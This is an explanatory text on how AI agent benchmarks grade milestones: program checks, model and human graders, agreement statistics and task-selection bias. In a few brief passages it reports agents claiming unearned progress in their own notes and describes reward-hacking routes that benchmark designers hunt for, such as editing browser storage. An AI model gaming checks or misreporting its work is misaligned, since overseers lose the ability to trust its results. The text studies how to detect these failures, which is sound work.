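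*Good Benchmarks* (2026) recommends that the correct solution investigate the problem as an agent would have to. A solution that jumps straight to the answer may depend on facts missing from the instructions. Checks on exact values need particular care, since a sign error in the designer's solution would make them reject every correct answer.

Designers can make near misses by damaging a correct solution. Zhang and colleagues take an agent's run and remove the last action that changed the database. In other benchmarks, they stop the solution script early or corrupt one of the files it produced.

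Preferably, someone who did not write the check should supply the second valid route. Yin and colleagues found that models often tested their checks on solutions that shared the checks' mistaken assumptions. In the banking task, the model's test solution also left out the harmless search. A human designer could easily make the same mistake.

The grading program must itself be tested. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) requires that grading not change the state being graded, that grading the same attempt twice give the same verdict, and that verdicts not depend on the order in which attempts are graded. It adds a variant of the do-nothing test in which the agent states the required outputs but never writes them to the database.

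The designer can also use mutation testing to find out whether the test attempts are thorough enough. This means deliberately changing one part of a check and rerunning all the attempts. If the designer deletes the comparison with $1,090.50 and every verdict stays the same, none of the attempts was testing the total.

Yin and colleagues applied six checks, including mutation testing, to 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and excluded 45 because of confirmed faults. They dropped all 37 tasks they had taken from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, 35 of them because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. This fault could have produced false passes even in tasks whose individual tests were well written.

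### What people found when they regraded WebArena-Lite

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a benchmark's existing checks reject good work. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on copies of shopping, forum, software-development and map websites. Its grading program checks the final result, such as the agent's answer or the state of a page.

The team ran GPT-5.5 once on each task in each of four settings, which differed in the number of actions allowed and in whether the agent received a written guide to the procedure. People then reviewed every attempt that the program had marked as failed. They gave priority to the state of the website, then to screenshots, and never accepted the agent's own notes over either. They changed a verdict only if the evidence showed that the agent had done what the task required.

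| Setting | Passed by the program | Successful after review | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 actions | 49 | 58 | 9 |
| 15 actions, with guide | 49 | 61 | 12 |
| 25 actions | 43 | 57 | 14 |
| 25 actions, with guide | 51 | 63 | 12 |

Across the four settings, the program missed 47 of 239 successes, or about 20%. Common causes were correct answers in an unexpected format, successful changes that the final check didn't detect, and attempts that reached the right result but ended with an action the program couldn't accept. These errors were more common in some settings than in others. Without the guide, the agent succeeded on six fewer tasks by the program's count when it had more actions available, but after review the difference was one.

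Gan and colleagues reviewed only the attempts the program had failed, so their corrections could raise the scores but not lower them. The program passed 192 of the 660 attempts (29%), and the review raised this to 239 (36%). If a tenth of the program's passes were also wrong, the true number would be about 220 (33%), but the number of false passes can't be determined from this review.

The team also classified the 102 genuine failures in the best setting. The agent scrolled up and down without learning anything new in 32 of them, ran out of actions while still exploring in 13, and answered too early in another 13.

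To measure progress within an attempt, reviewers divided each task into milestones and recorded the share that were true after every action. This share falls if the agent undoes a milestone, so Gan and colleagues also record attained progress, the highest share so far, much like AgentBoard's progress rate. Attained progress can be lower than the share of milestones the agent ever reached. For example, if an agent on a task with five milestones saves the receipts, deletes them and then enters the correct total, the share goes from 0.2 to 0 and back to 0.2. Attained progress is therefore 0.2, even though the agent reached two of the five milestones.

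In 40 failed attempts that used up all their actions and had enough evidence to analyse, the agent's highest progress averaged 56.2%. Eight reached at least 80%, and none reached 100%. But the agent claimed 100% in its own notes in seven of the 102 failures, which is a good reason not to use those notes as evidence for milestones.

### Program checks first in ThinkingBox

A designer can reduce false fails by checking records with a program and wording with a language model. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a system that does this across 507 tasks in areas such as travel, retail and insurance. A language model plays the customer, and every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the same records.

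In one task, a customer wants a quiet hotel room, away from lifts and ice machines. The agent has to add the request to the booking, close the support ticket with the right resolution, and tell the customer that the hotel can't guarantee the room.

ThinkingBox first compares hashes of the actual and expected databases. A hash is a short code calculated from the contents, and any difference in the records changes it. This check catches an agent that promises the room but leaves the booking unchanged, or one that alters the wrong booking along the way. A model then gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the reply says that the preference is subject to availability. An agent could word this in many ways, so a search for fixed text would probably reject some good replies.

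Comparing the whole database can be too strict. An agent that recorded the same request in different words would fail unless the booking tool restricted what the agent could enter. Microsoft also shows a version that checks only the relevant fields. This allows harmless differences in other fields, but it would miss an unwanted change to another customer's booking.

Neither version requires a fixed order of tool calls, which count only when the task requires or forbids a particular action.

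According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, ThinkingBox hides the grading details from the agent and reports infrastructure failures separately from the agent's failures. It grades each attempt only as pass or fail, so a designer who wanted partial scores would have to report the result of each check.

Microsoft tested 12 models, with 20 attempts per task, and sorted the failed attempts by their main cause. On average, 77.5% involved a tool error or failed search that the agent never recovered from, 12.1% made the wrong change to the records, and 2.5% never attempted the required change. The other 7.9% failed mainly because of what the agent told the customer, so the grading model's verdicts probably determined a small share of the results.

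## Checking milestones with language models and people

A program can't tell whether the message to the manager in the expense claim task asks a clear question, so a person or a language model has to read it. Language models now do most of this reading because they are cheap and fast. People mainly grade a sample of attempts, so that evaluators can check how often the model agrees with the human graders.

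### How a model grader reaches a verdict

A model grader receives a milestone, some evidence from an attempt, and instructions for deciding whether the attempt reached the milestone. The designer chooses how much of the log to show the grader, how many milestones to ask about at once, what counts as evidence, and which verdicts to allow.

Logs can be too long for a model to read at once, and most of a log is irrelevant to any particular milestone. In DeepRed, a benchmark of hacking exercises by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, one model therefore turns the log into a step-by-step summary and another grades the summary. This makes grading easier, but the grader can't recover anything the summary left out. If the summary of an expense claim records only that the agent "messaged the manager about the hotel receipt", the grader can't tell the vague message from the clear one, so the summary needs to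 quote the message.

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 200 long web tasks, grades attempts without a summary. Its grader runs once for each criterion, and each time it gets that criterion and every screenshot and action from the attempt. This stops a verdict on one criterion from influencing the next, but the grader has to read the whole attempt six times for a task with six criteria. DeepRed's grader gets the full rubric at once and returns all its verdicts in a fixed format that a program can read.

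The rules on evidence matter because agents often describe their work too generously. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* presents a method, GCPC, whose grader can count only the tool output and file contents that appear in the log, not the agent's claims about its own progress. DeepRed is less strict. Every five steps, its agents write down what they think is happening and what they plan to do next. The summariser sees these notes because they help explain the actions that follow, but it might repeat the agent's beliefs about its progress as facts.

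Finally, the grader needs a way to report that the evidence is missing. GCPC allows it to answer yes, no or "abstain". For the message to the manager, a grader with these rules should decide as follows:

| What the log shows | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The hotel receipt has the date 14 May, but the trip ended on 7 May. Should I include it?" | Pass | The message gives the conflict and asks for a decision |
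| "Please look at the hotel receipt" | Fail | The manager can't tell what the problem is |
| A command that sent a message, without the text | Cannot tell | The message may or may not have been clear |
| Only the agent's final report, which says that it asked about the dates | Cannot tell | The agent's claim is not evidence |

GCPC leaves undecided items out of the score. If a checklist has eight items and the grader passes five, fails one and abstains on two, the score is 5/6 = 0.83. Counting the abstentions as failures would lower the agent's score to 5/8 = 0.63 because of a poor log. But leaving them out can produce a high score from very few items, so GCPC also reports the share of items the grader could decide, here 6/8 = 75%.

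### Measuring agreement with kappa and alpha

The usual way to test a model grader is to have people grade the same attempts and compare the verdicts. The percentage of matching verdicts is a poor measure by itself. If agents reach only a fifth of the milestones, a grader that marks every milestone as missed will match a perfect human grader 80% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose a person and a model grade the same 100 milestones:

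| | Model: pass | Model: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: pass | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Person: fail | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 75 = 90 milestones, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.90. If each had given out the same number of passes and fails at random, both would have passed a milestone with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both would have failed it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is therefore 0.68. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the two graders achieved:

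κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance. The grader that fails everything gets a kappa of 0, despite its 80% agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same scale but compares the graders' disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with more than two graders, missing verdicts, and ratings such as marks out of ten.

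Kappa doesn't distinguish wrong fails from wrong passes. In the table, the model wrongly fails 5 of the 20 milestones that the agent reached (25%) and wrongly passes 5 of the 80 that it didn't (6%). Kappa also gives the person's verdicts no more weight than the model's, so a low value could mean that the person was careless or that the milestone was vague. A benchmark should therefore measure agreement between people before measuring agreement between people and a model.

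### DeepRed's graders and summarisers

Al-Kaswan and colleagues had four people check 60 logs for milestones. The logs came from three models that each attempted the ten exercises twice. Two people checked each log, without knowing which model had produced it. Alpha was 0.819 across the group, and the average kappa between pairs of people was 0.78. This is good agreement for a task that requires reading long technical logs, and it suggests that the milestones were clear.

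They then tested three summarisers with four graders and calculated the average kappa between each combination and the human raters:

| Grader | Summary by Gemini 3 Flash | Summary by GPT 4.1 Nano | Summary by Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.38 | −0.26 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.71 | 0.57 | −0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.66 | −0.31 |
| GPT 4.1 Nano | 0.49 | 0.19 | −0.11 |

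The best combination of summariser and grader reached 0.72, close to the agreement between people. Results depended heavily on the summariser. Grok 4.1 Fast was one of the best graders when it worked from Gemini's summaries, but no grader produced useful results from Grok's own summaries.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that weak summaries erased or distorted the evidence. Erasure alone doesn't seem enough to explain the result, since a grader with no useful evidence should have a kappa near 0. Values around −0.3 mean that the verdicts were wrong more often than expected by chance, so the summaries may have been misleading. A fault in the software connecting the two models could also produce this pattern. In either case, a designer who tested only the grader, using good summaries, would have missed the problem.

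The 0.72 is probably a little higher than the grader would score on new logs, because it is the highest of twelve values that all came from the same 60 logs. Those logs also cover only two of the ten models in the main results. If the other eight write their commands or notes differently, the grader could be more or less accurate on them.

Even so, grading with the models saves a lot of time. Raters needed about an hour per log once they had learned the exercises, and at that rate the 120 human gradings come to three weeks of full-time work. The main experiment produced another 300 logs, and the two models can grade each one in a few minutes.

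### One verdict per criterion or one for the whole attempt

A simpler approach is to show a model the task and the attempt and ask whether the agent succeeded. Jang and colleagues compared this with their method, which passes an attempt only if the grader judges every criterion met. Human annotators had marked each criterion as met or not met in 120 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6.

The overall verdict had a kappa of 0.508 with the human labels, and the verdict built from criteria had a kappa of 0.849. The paper also gives precision (the share of the grader's passes that were correct), recall (the share of real successes that it passed) and accuracy. Together these are enough to work out how often each method made each kind of error:

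| | One overall verdict | Pass only if every criterion passes |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa with people | 0.508 | 0.849 |
| Successful attempts that the grader failed | 30% | 3% |
| Failed attempts that the grader passed | 17% | 13% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from reducing false fails. A model that has to give a one-word verdict on an hour of browsing seems to find some reason to reject it. Asking about each criterion separately removes most false fails but has much less effect on false passes.

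The same calculation for single criteria gives a worse result than the reported kappa of 0.788 suggests. The grader failed only 4% of the criteria that the agent had met, but it passed about 19% of those that the agent had not met. The second error rate is easy to miss because the agent had met about three-quarters of the criteria, so only 6% of the grader's passes were wrong.

The comparison somewhat favours the criteria. The human labels were also sets of verdicts on criteria, so a person could not record that an attempt was good enough overall. The overall verdict came from a grader designed for another benchmark, and the grader's prompt may account for part of the gap. The sample size is also unclear. At about six criteria per task, 120 attempts should give about 735 verdicts, but the paper reports 1,225, the number of criteria in the whole benchmark.

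The choice of grading method can still change how models rank. On the full benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher success rate than GPT-5.4 under the overall verdict (25.0% to 21.5%) but a lower one under grading by criterion (31.0% to 33.5%).

### Writing a checklist before seeing any attempts

Jang and colleagues had a model draft their criteria, and one of the researchers then checked every item. GCPC is meant to reduce this work by having people write general rules once for all tasks. The rules cover how to phrase an item, where it may come from, and which items to reject.

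For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 follows the rules to write a checklist from the task instruction and the benchmark's own test program. It isn't given any attempts, results or model solutions, so it can't shape the checklist around what a particular agent did. Each item must include an exact quotation from the instruction. A program checks that the quotation appears there, that any test the item refers to exists, and that the item states a requirement instead of copying test code. The checklist is then fixed for every attempt at the task. On SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 tasks that measures whether written procedures ("skills") help agents, this produced 713 items, with a median of eight per task.

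The quotations make it harder for the model to invent requirements, but they don't help it find ones the instruction leaves out, such as asking the manager about the hotel receipt.

GPT-5.4-mini grades the attempts. It comes from a different company than the model that wrote the checklists, so the two are less likely to miss the same things. A script can then add the benchmark's official result as one more item. In one attempt, the log supported all nine items but the saved file failed the official test, so the score fell from 9/9 to 9/10.

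To test whether the checklists were worth the extra work, the researchers also had the same model give each attempt a single score out of ten. They compared the two methods by AUC, which is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen attempt that passed the official test higher than a randomly chosen one that failed, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

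GCPC's AUC was 0.689, compared with 0.619 for the single mark. On attempts that both methods scored, the estimated difference was 0.056 (95% interval −0.002 to 0.118). The checklists probably help, but the interval just includes zero, and neither method separates passes from failures well.

Asking the same five questions for every task gave an AUC of 0.613, so the advantage doesn't come just from asking several questions. TICK, an older method that writes yes-or-no questions from the instruction, got 0.598, or 0.610 after the researchers adapted its wording to agents. These figures come from slightly different sets of attempts, so small differences between them mean little.

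The checklists did better at matching human preferences. Five people compared attempts at the same task, 96 attempts in all, before seeing any checklist. GCPC matched their preference in 73.0% of the pairs it could compare, compared with 69.1% for TICK, 61.3% for the single mark, and 56.9% for the five fixed questions. Correlation with people's ratings of overall progress was modest, at 0.382 for GCPC and 0.218 for the single mark, and the intervals overlap heavily.

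*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* also uses the scores to look for effects that pass rates miss. In 879 pairs of attempts, the agent failed both with a skill and without it. The score was more than 0.10 higher with the skill in 20.9% of these pairs and more than 0.10 lower in 18.7%. Regrading the same attempt typically changes the score by much less than 0.10. But agents also behave differently from one attempt to the next, and since gains and losses were almost equally common, this variation could explain many of them.

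### When the log doesn't contain the answer

The people in the GCPC study also had trouble telling success from failure. They read only the logs, and their average progress score was 8.86 out of 10 for attempts that passed the official test and 7.88 for attempts that failed it.

Part of the reason is that they were rating progress, and many of the failed attempts had completed most of the task. But the mistakes were also hard to see in the logs. A log typically shows the agent writing a file, a message that the command succeeded, and perhaps the first few lines of the result. It doesn't show a wrong formula further down the spreadsheet, which the official test finds only because it opens the file. When the researchers added the official results to GCPC's scores, agreement with human preferences fell from 73.0% to 65.6%, presumably because the scores now reflected mistakes that the people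 couldn't see.

The problem is clearest in bug fixes. The researchers applied GCPC to one successful and one unsuccessful attempt at each of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The grader could decide enough criteria to score both attempts in 74 pairs, and it gave both the same score in 58 of those. In one pair, both attempts met all three criteria taken from the bug report, and only the official tests, which the agent never ran, showed that one fix was wrong. Across the benchmark, the grader abstained on 42.1% of the criteria.

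On Terminal-Bench, whose command-line tasks leave more evidence in the log, the successful attempt scored higher in 40 of 69 pairs, lower in two, and the same in 27. In one failed attempt to set up a package server, the agent met four of six criteria and received a fair score of 0.67. The package had the right name, version and function, and it could be imported, but the agent had never built it for distribution or started the server.

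Stricter grading doesn't solve the problem of missing evidence. When the researchers counted every abstention as a failure, the difference between the average scores of passing and failing attempts rose from 0.338 to 0.445. Both figures include the official result. The increase isn't a real improvement, because it comes from treating gaps in the log as mistakes by the agent, and the researchers rejected this approach.

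Even when the log contains the evidence, the grader may not use it. To test this, the researchers took 218 items that the grader had passed, found the evidence that settled each one, and replaced it everywhere in the log with a plausible but wrong value, such as $1,081.50 instead of $1,090.50 in an expense claim. The grader then failed 73.5% of the items, and either failed or abstained on 78.1%. It still passed the other 22%.

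That is close to the 19% of unmet criteria that the grader in Odysseys passed. The two tests are different, but in both, a model grader accepted about one in five of the wrong results. The replacement test is also easy to copy, because a designer can create a near miss for the model grader by editing a few characters in any correct log.

### Reading milestones from screenshots

Many agents work by clicking and typing on a screen, and their attempts leave a series of screenshots instead of a text log. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use Qwen3-VL-Plus, a model that reads images, to grade these screenshots in *WindowsWorld*, a benchmark of 181 office tasks on Windows. Their milestones describe what should be true, such as a file being open, and they removed any that named a particular button or menu.

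To test the grader, two people marked 518 milestones from attempts at 100 tasks and settled any disagreements. The model's kappa with their consensus was 0.87, with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 0.91. For the final result of each task it was 0.83, but the interval is wider, from 0.67 to 0.95, because there were only 100 verdicts. The 0.87 is higher than any kappa for the model graders in DeepRed or Odysseys, but it isn't directly comparable with DeepRed's figures because two people who settle their differences produce more reliable labels than either would alone.

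Most of the grader's errors came from what the screenshots did not show. It gave false passes when an action seemed to have worked but another window covered the result. It gave false fails when the agent reached a milestone briefly and then minimised or switched the window. Averages over a whole task hide some of these errors, since a false pass and a false fail cancel out.

Some of these errors are avoidable. In one task, the agent has to crop a logo to a square, save it under a new name and email it. A program could open the saved file and check that the image is square, whatever was on the screen at the time. Li and colleagues used the model for every milestone, which is simpler to build but less accurate for milestones that a program could check from a file.

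Qwen3-VL-Plus was also one of the agents in the benchmark, so it graded its own attempts. It reached less than 20% of the milestones on average, compared with up to 50% for Gemini 3 Flash. These scores show no obvious bias towards its own attempts, but they don't prove that the grading was fair. A better test would be to compare how often it wrongly passed its own attempts with how often it wrongly passed other agents' attempts.

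### What people still do better

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 305 computer tasks from NVIDIA, includes the largest comparison of human and model graders. The tasks have 2,814 subgoals, and the agent must complete each one before starting the next. For every step of an attempt at each task, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. This produced 67,264 labels.

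A second person independently labelled the same attempts, which gives a standard for judging the models. The next table shows the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. The last two columns use macro-F1, a score out of 100 that accounts for both false positives and false negatives. It gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" labels, so a grader can't do well by always choosing the more common one.

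| Question about each step | Kappa between two people | Second person's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The most important question for milestones is whether the agent completed the subgoal at any point in the attempt. The model matched the annotator on 94.1% of subgoals and a second person matched on 95.6%, so using people instead of the model would gain little.

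The model did far worse on feasibility. People judged that the agent was attempting something impossible, such as choosing a menu option that didn't exist, in 15.3% of cases. The model gave that judgement in only 5.1% of cases, or 9.7% with reasoning turned off. This matters when a milestone requires the agent to stop at an impossible subgoal, because a grader that wrongly labels the subgoal possible will mark a sensible decision to give up as a failure.

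People also disagreed most about feasibility and progress, and Wang and colleagues suspect that both are partly matters of opinion. A grader can't easily tell whether a subgoal is impossible if the option it needs might be in a menu the agent hasn't opened. If a step adds a new function to a program but also introduces a bug, graders can reasonably disagree about whether it is progress.

The human labels took an annotator between 5 and 20 hours per task, and the whole project took more than 5,000 hours, an average of over 16 per task. GPT-5.6 Sol graded all 305 attempts for about $250, or 82 cents each. The smallest model in the same family, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost about 5 cents per attempt and still agreed with the human labels on 91.2% of subgoals.

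Wang and colleagues sent each attempt to the grader in a single request, with up to several hundred screenshots. Of the models they tried, only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests this large, while the Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors. The final benchmark therefore uses GPT-5.6 Sol to grade agents, including itself. It ranked itself below four Claude models, which is mildly reassuring evidence that it doesn't favor itself, but this evidence has the same weakness as the evidence from WindowsWorld.

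Human graders need oversight even when they are qualified. Wang and colleagues first had reviewers comment on the annotators' finished labels. The reviewers were good at spotting individual mistakes but couldn't check hundreds of steps thoroughly. The team then had reviewers label each attempt themselves before seeing the annotator's version, and software highlighted the differences. The team also banned annotators from using language models, because a comparison between a model and people could otherwise easily become a comparison between two models. They looked for signs of violations, such as repetitive answers or suspiciously fast work.

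People grade much less consistently when the question is broad. In the GCPC study, alpha was 0.466 for ratings of overall progress and 1.00 for individual criteria, although the second figure comes from just 12 criteria that two people had both graded. Similarly, a model in Odysseys did better with specific questions.

A model grader gives consistent scores when rerun, but a different model can rank the attempts differently. When the researchers ran GCPC's grader three times on the same 116 attempts, alpha was 0.905. When they replaced it with Claude Haiku 4.5, the two models' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.615. Benchmark maintainers who change the grader, perhaps because the old model is no longer available, should regrade old attempts before comparing them with new ones.

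The main advantage of human graders is that they can look for more evidence. The reviewers in the study by Gan and colleagues could inspect the state of the website, which helped them find successes that the program had missed. The people who rated SkillsBench attempts had only the logs and could barely tell passes from failures. Designers who use human graders should therefore give them the finished files and databases as well as a record of what the agent did.

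Designers can also use disagreements between human graders to improve the rubric. If two graders of the expense claim disagree about whether a message was "clear", the designer can replace that word with a requirement that the message identify the hotel receipt, say that its date falls after the trip, and ask whether to include it. That version is likely to be easier for a model to grade as well.

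## Which tasks each kind of grading can include

Designers who want automatic grading usually choose tasks to suit it. They leave out tasks that no program could grade, and in some of the tasks they keep, they ignore the parts a program can't check, such as whether code is easy to read. Either choice can make the score a poor guide to how an agent would do in real work.

### What a program needs from a task

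A program can check only observable results, so a polite phone call to the hotel can't be a milestone unless someone records it.

The acceptable answers must also form a bounded set that the designer can describe in advance. This is easy if the total must be $1,090.50, within half a cent, but impossible if the logo must look professional.

Every attempt should start from the same state, so the environment has to be resettable. Otherwise, an agent might find a claim that the previous agent had already submitted. In DeepRed, Al-Kaswan and colleagues reset the target after each attempt and restore the attacking machine from a clean copy, which removes stray files, passwords and command history. Nobody can reset a live website this way, or undo the fact that a client has already read another agent's proposal.

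Finally, the designer needs to know the routes to the goal. This matters more for grading milestones than for grading completion, because a program can't credit progress along a route that nobody has described.

With a model grader, there is mainly less need for a task to have a bounded set of answers. The model can recognise a clear message that the designer didn't anticipate, but it still needs evidence to read, and each agent still needs a fresh start. Human graders can also look for missing evidence and follow an unfamiliar route, but they cost much more. The next table shows how these differences affect six types of task.

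| Task type | What a program misses | What a model grader misses | What a human grader costs or misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | Readability, documentation, and bugs that the tests don't cover | Bugs that appear only when the code runs | Expert time; reviewers disagree about quality |
| Form filling | The quality of free text, such as a question to a manager | Small errors in figures | Time spent on fields that code could compare instantly |
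| Open research | Almost everything except short factual answers | Important findings that the rubric doesn't mention | Hours of reading, often by specialists |
| Design | Everything except measurable properties, such as size and file format | Work that meets every criterion but looks amateurish | Time; some disagreement about taste |
| Negotiation | Honesty, tact, and the relationship afterwards | How a real counterpart would have reacted | Repeatability, since people don't negotiate the same way twice |
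| Physical work | Most results outside a simulator | Anything the cameras don't show clearly | Robot time, and someone to watch each trial |

The entries for negotiation and open research are mostly inference. Some benchmarks do use models to grade research. Mind2Web 2, for example, gives its model graders a tree of criteria for each search task, according to *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*. But graders using a fixed set of criteria can't give credit for a discovery that the writer of the criteria didn't expect, and people often do research to make such discoveries.

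Combining graders reduces some of the losses. A model that reads a patch and is also given the test results can comment on both style and function. But for negotiation and physical work, much of the loss comes from having to simulate the other person or the physical world, and adding another grader doesn't remove that need.

### Tasks chosen to suit the grader

The need for milestones limited which hacking exercises Al-Kaswan and colleagues could use. They chose only exercises that an agent could solve entirely from a command line, that came as virtual machines they could run and reset, and that had a public walkthrough and identifiable stages. The exercises also had to be of low to moderate difficulty, because current agents rarely finish harder ones. All ten come from one website, HackMyVM, and each has a single route to the flag.

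These are sensible rules for a benchmark, but they exclude much of real hacking. An attacker on a real network has no walkthrough and doesn't know whether a way in exists. The agents did best on common types of exercise and worst when they had to discover something unusual or adapt over a long attempt. The work that the rules exclude probably requires both more often, so the best agent's 35% may overstate how well it would do on a wider selection. The team has set aside 20 harder exercises for future agents, but these also come from public collections.

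AISI, which built the 32-step simulated attack, began with hidden-string exercises. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about this work, Ghanem (2025) explains that these exercises are appealing because they are easy to grade by string matching and public contests show how long people take to solve them, but that AISI found them too narrow.

But a typical exercise runs on Linux, so it tests skills in only one operating system. Each machine can usually reach every other, so a quick scan reveals the whole layout. There are few false leads and rarely any monitoring for the attacker to avoid. Finding the string also doesn't show that the agent could get data out of the network unnoticed or interfere with real equipment.

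None of this is due to string matching itself. As Ghanem says, a designer could add monitoring, false leads or a Windows machine to an ordinary exercise. AISI decided instead to build cyber ranges, which are realistic networks for practising attacks. On a range, evaluators can check whether the agent set off an alarm or changed the behaviour of a simulated industrial controller. A program can often do this checking, so AISI gets more varied tasks and keeps automatic grading.

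The work shifts from grading tasks to building ranges. A good range needs firewalls, several operating systems and realistic monitoring, and Ghanem suspects that few exist because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. Generating ranges with software takes less work, but it tends to leave out the connections that make a network believable, such as a document on one machine that reveals the layout of another part of the network. Even the handmade ranges did not test whether an agent could trick an employee into giving up a password, because they assumed that the attacker already had access.

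### How OSWorld 2.0 makes office work checkable

*OSWorld 2.0* goes further than most benchmarks in adapting ordinary work to programmatic checks. Real websites change their layout, block automated visitors and can't be reset, so the designers built 31 sites, including versions of Gmail, Slack and an online bank. Each site keeps its contents in a structured file. The designers write the starting contents, the agent uses the site through a browser, and a program then checks the file. Most sites have invented names, such as MailHub, partly so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't end up in the real Gmail.

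The program compares the final state with the task's roughly 27 milestones, in no fixed order. Some tasks also involve another person, played by a language model using only the facts it has for the task. In one task, an agent applying for a visa document has to notice that a financial certificate shows $12,000 when the programme costs $18,000, and ask the user for a new one. Only six of the 108 tasks require the agent to ask the user about a problem, and in ten, new information arrives while the agent is working.

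Model graders determine 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score for any task. They answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email suits its context or an edited image meets the visual requirements. The designers tested each grading prompt on correct results and on wrong results that looked similar, and kept it only if the models graded both consistently well.

Before a task enters the benchmark, a coding agent writes tests for its scoring rules, two people independently complete the task, and several frontier agents attempt it. The designers then look for false passes and false fails.

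To find false passes, they look for ways to earn credit without doing what the user asked, such as editing browser storage or a project's metadata. They review the scoring rules by hand, have coding agents write tests that try to exploit them, and read the agents' attempts. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but its check covers only the places along the way, an agent could pass with a driving route.

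The designers look for false fails, which are good solutions that lose credit, often because of harmless formatting differences. If the valid answers form a bounded set, the designers loosen the check or give the question to a model grader with a narrow checklist. Otherwise, they make the instruction more specific or remove the task.

This last rule makes scores more reliable, but it also determines what kind of work the benchmark contains. Suppose a task asks for "a persuasive summary for the board". The designer could change this to "a one-page summary with the budget, the deadline and two risks", which is much easier to check. But the agent would no longer have to decide what the board needs to know, which was probably the hardest part of the original task.

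The 11.53% is the share that remained after the designers chose functional checks wherever possible and removed tasks they couldn't make checkable, so it also isn't an estimate of how much office work requires judgement.

The audits also leave some uncertainty about the scores. The researchers had GPT-5.5 label attempts by four models, and people verified the labels. Depending on the model, 30.6% to 42.6% of attempts had a possible mismatch between the state of the task and the state that the environment or grader recorded. The label also covers expired sessions, missing files and unexpected resets, so these figures aren't rates of grading error. But they are high enough that someone should check how many of these attempts deserved a different score.

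### Why a count of checkable milestones can mislead

*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* contains a count that seems to show how much of an agent's work a program could check. The model that wrote the checklists also recorded how a grader could verify each of the 713 items:

| How a grader could verify the item | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark already has a test for it | 82.3% | 587 |
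| A program could check it, but no test exists | 14.9% | 106 |
| It requires judgement | 2.8% | 20 |

Programs could check 97% of the items, but that share may not hold for everything agents do, because the items come from 87 tasks that all had an official grading program. The sample therefore excluded any task that no program could grade. The model also read the grading program before it wrote each checklist, which probably steered it towards requirements that already had tests.

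The count is more useful for reviewing existing tests. Even in tasks built for programmatic checks, about one in seven requirements had no test, although a program could apparently check them.

### How selection changes a score

Some invented numbers show the effect of leaving tasks out. Suppose that a program can grade 60% of the tasks in a job, and an agent succeeds at half of them. On the other 40% of tasks, it succeeds only 20% of the time. The agent's true success rate on the whole job is

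0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.38

A benchmark made only of the checkable tasks would report 50%, even if its grader never made a mistake.

In general, let c be the share of tasks that a program can grade, p_c the agent's success rate on those, and p_u its success rate on the rest. The benchmark overstates the true rate by

p_c − [c × p_c + (1 − c) × p_u] = (1 − c)(p_c − p_u)

Here that is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The formula doesn't include the number of tasks in the benchmark, so adding more checkable tasks makes the estimate more precise without correcting its error.

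Selection can also reverse a ranking:

| | Checkable tasks (60%) | Other tasks (40%) | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 50% | 20% | 38% |
| Agent Q | 45% | 40% | 43% |

The benchmark would rank Agent P first, although Agent Q is better at the job.

A benchmark limited to checkable tasks also overstates progress if agents improve faster at those tasks than at others. This is plausible because developers often train models with automatic rewards, which need the same kind of checks. Suppose a new version of Agent P raises its success rate from 50% to 80% on checkable tasks and from 20% to 30% on the rest. The benchmark shows a gain of 30 points, while success on the whole job rises from 38% to 60%, a gain of 22 points.

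The benchmark can also understate the agent's ability, if the agent is better at the tasks that a program can't grade and p_u is therefore higher than p_c. Without evidence about the other 40% of tasks, the benchmark's score of 50% shows only that the true rate is between 30% and 70%.

### Patches that pass the tests but aren't ready to use

A benchmark can include a type of work without grading everything that makes the work good. METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI agents, tested this on software repair in August 2025. Its *Research Update* compares test results with human review on 18 issues from two open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours each.

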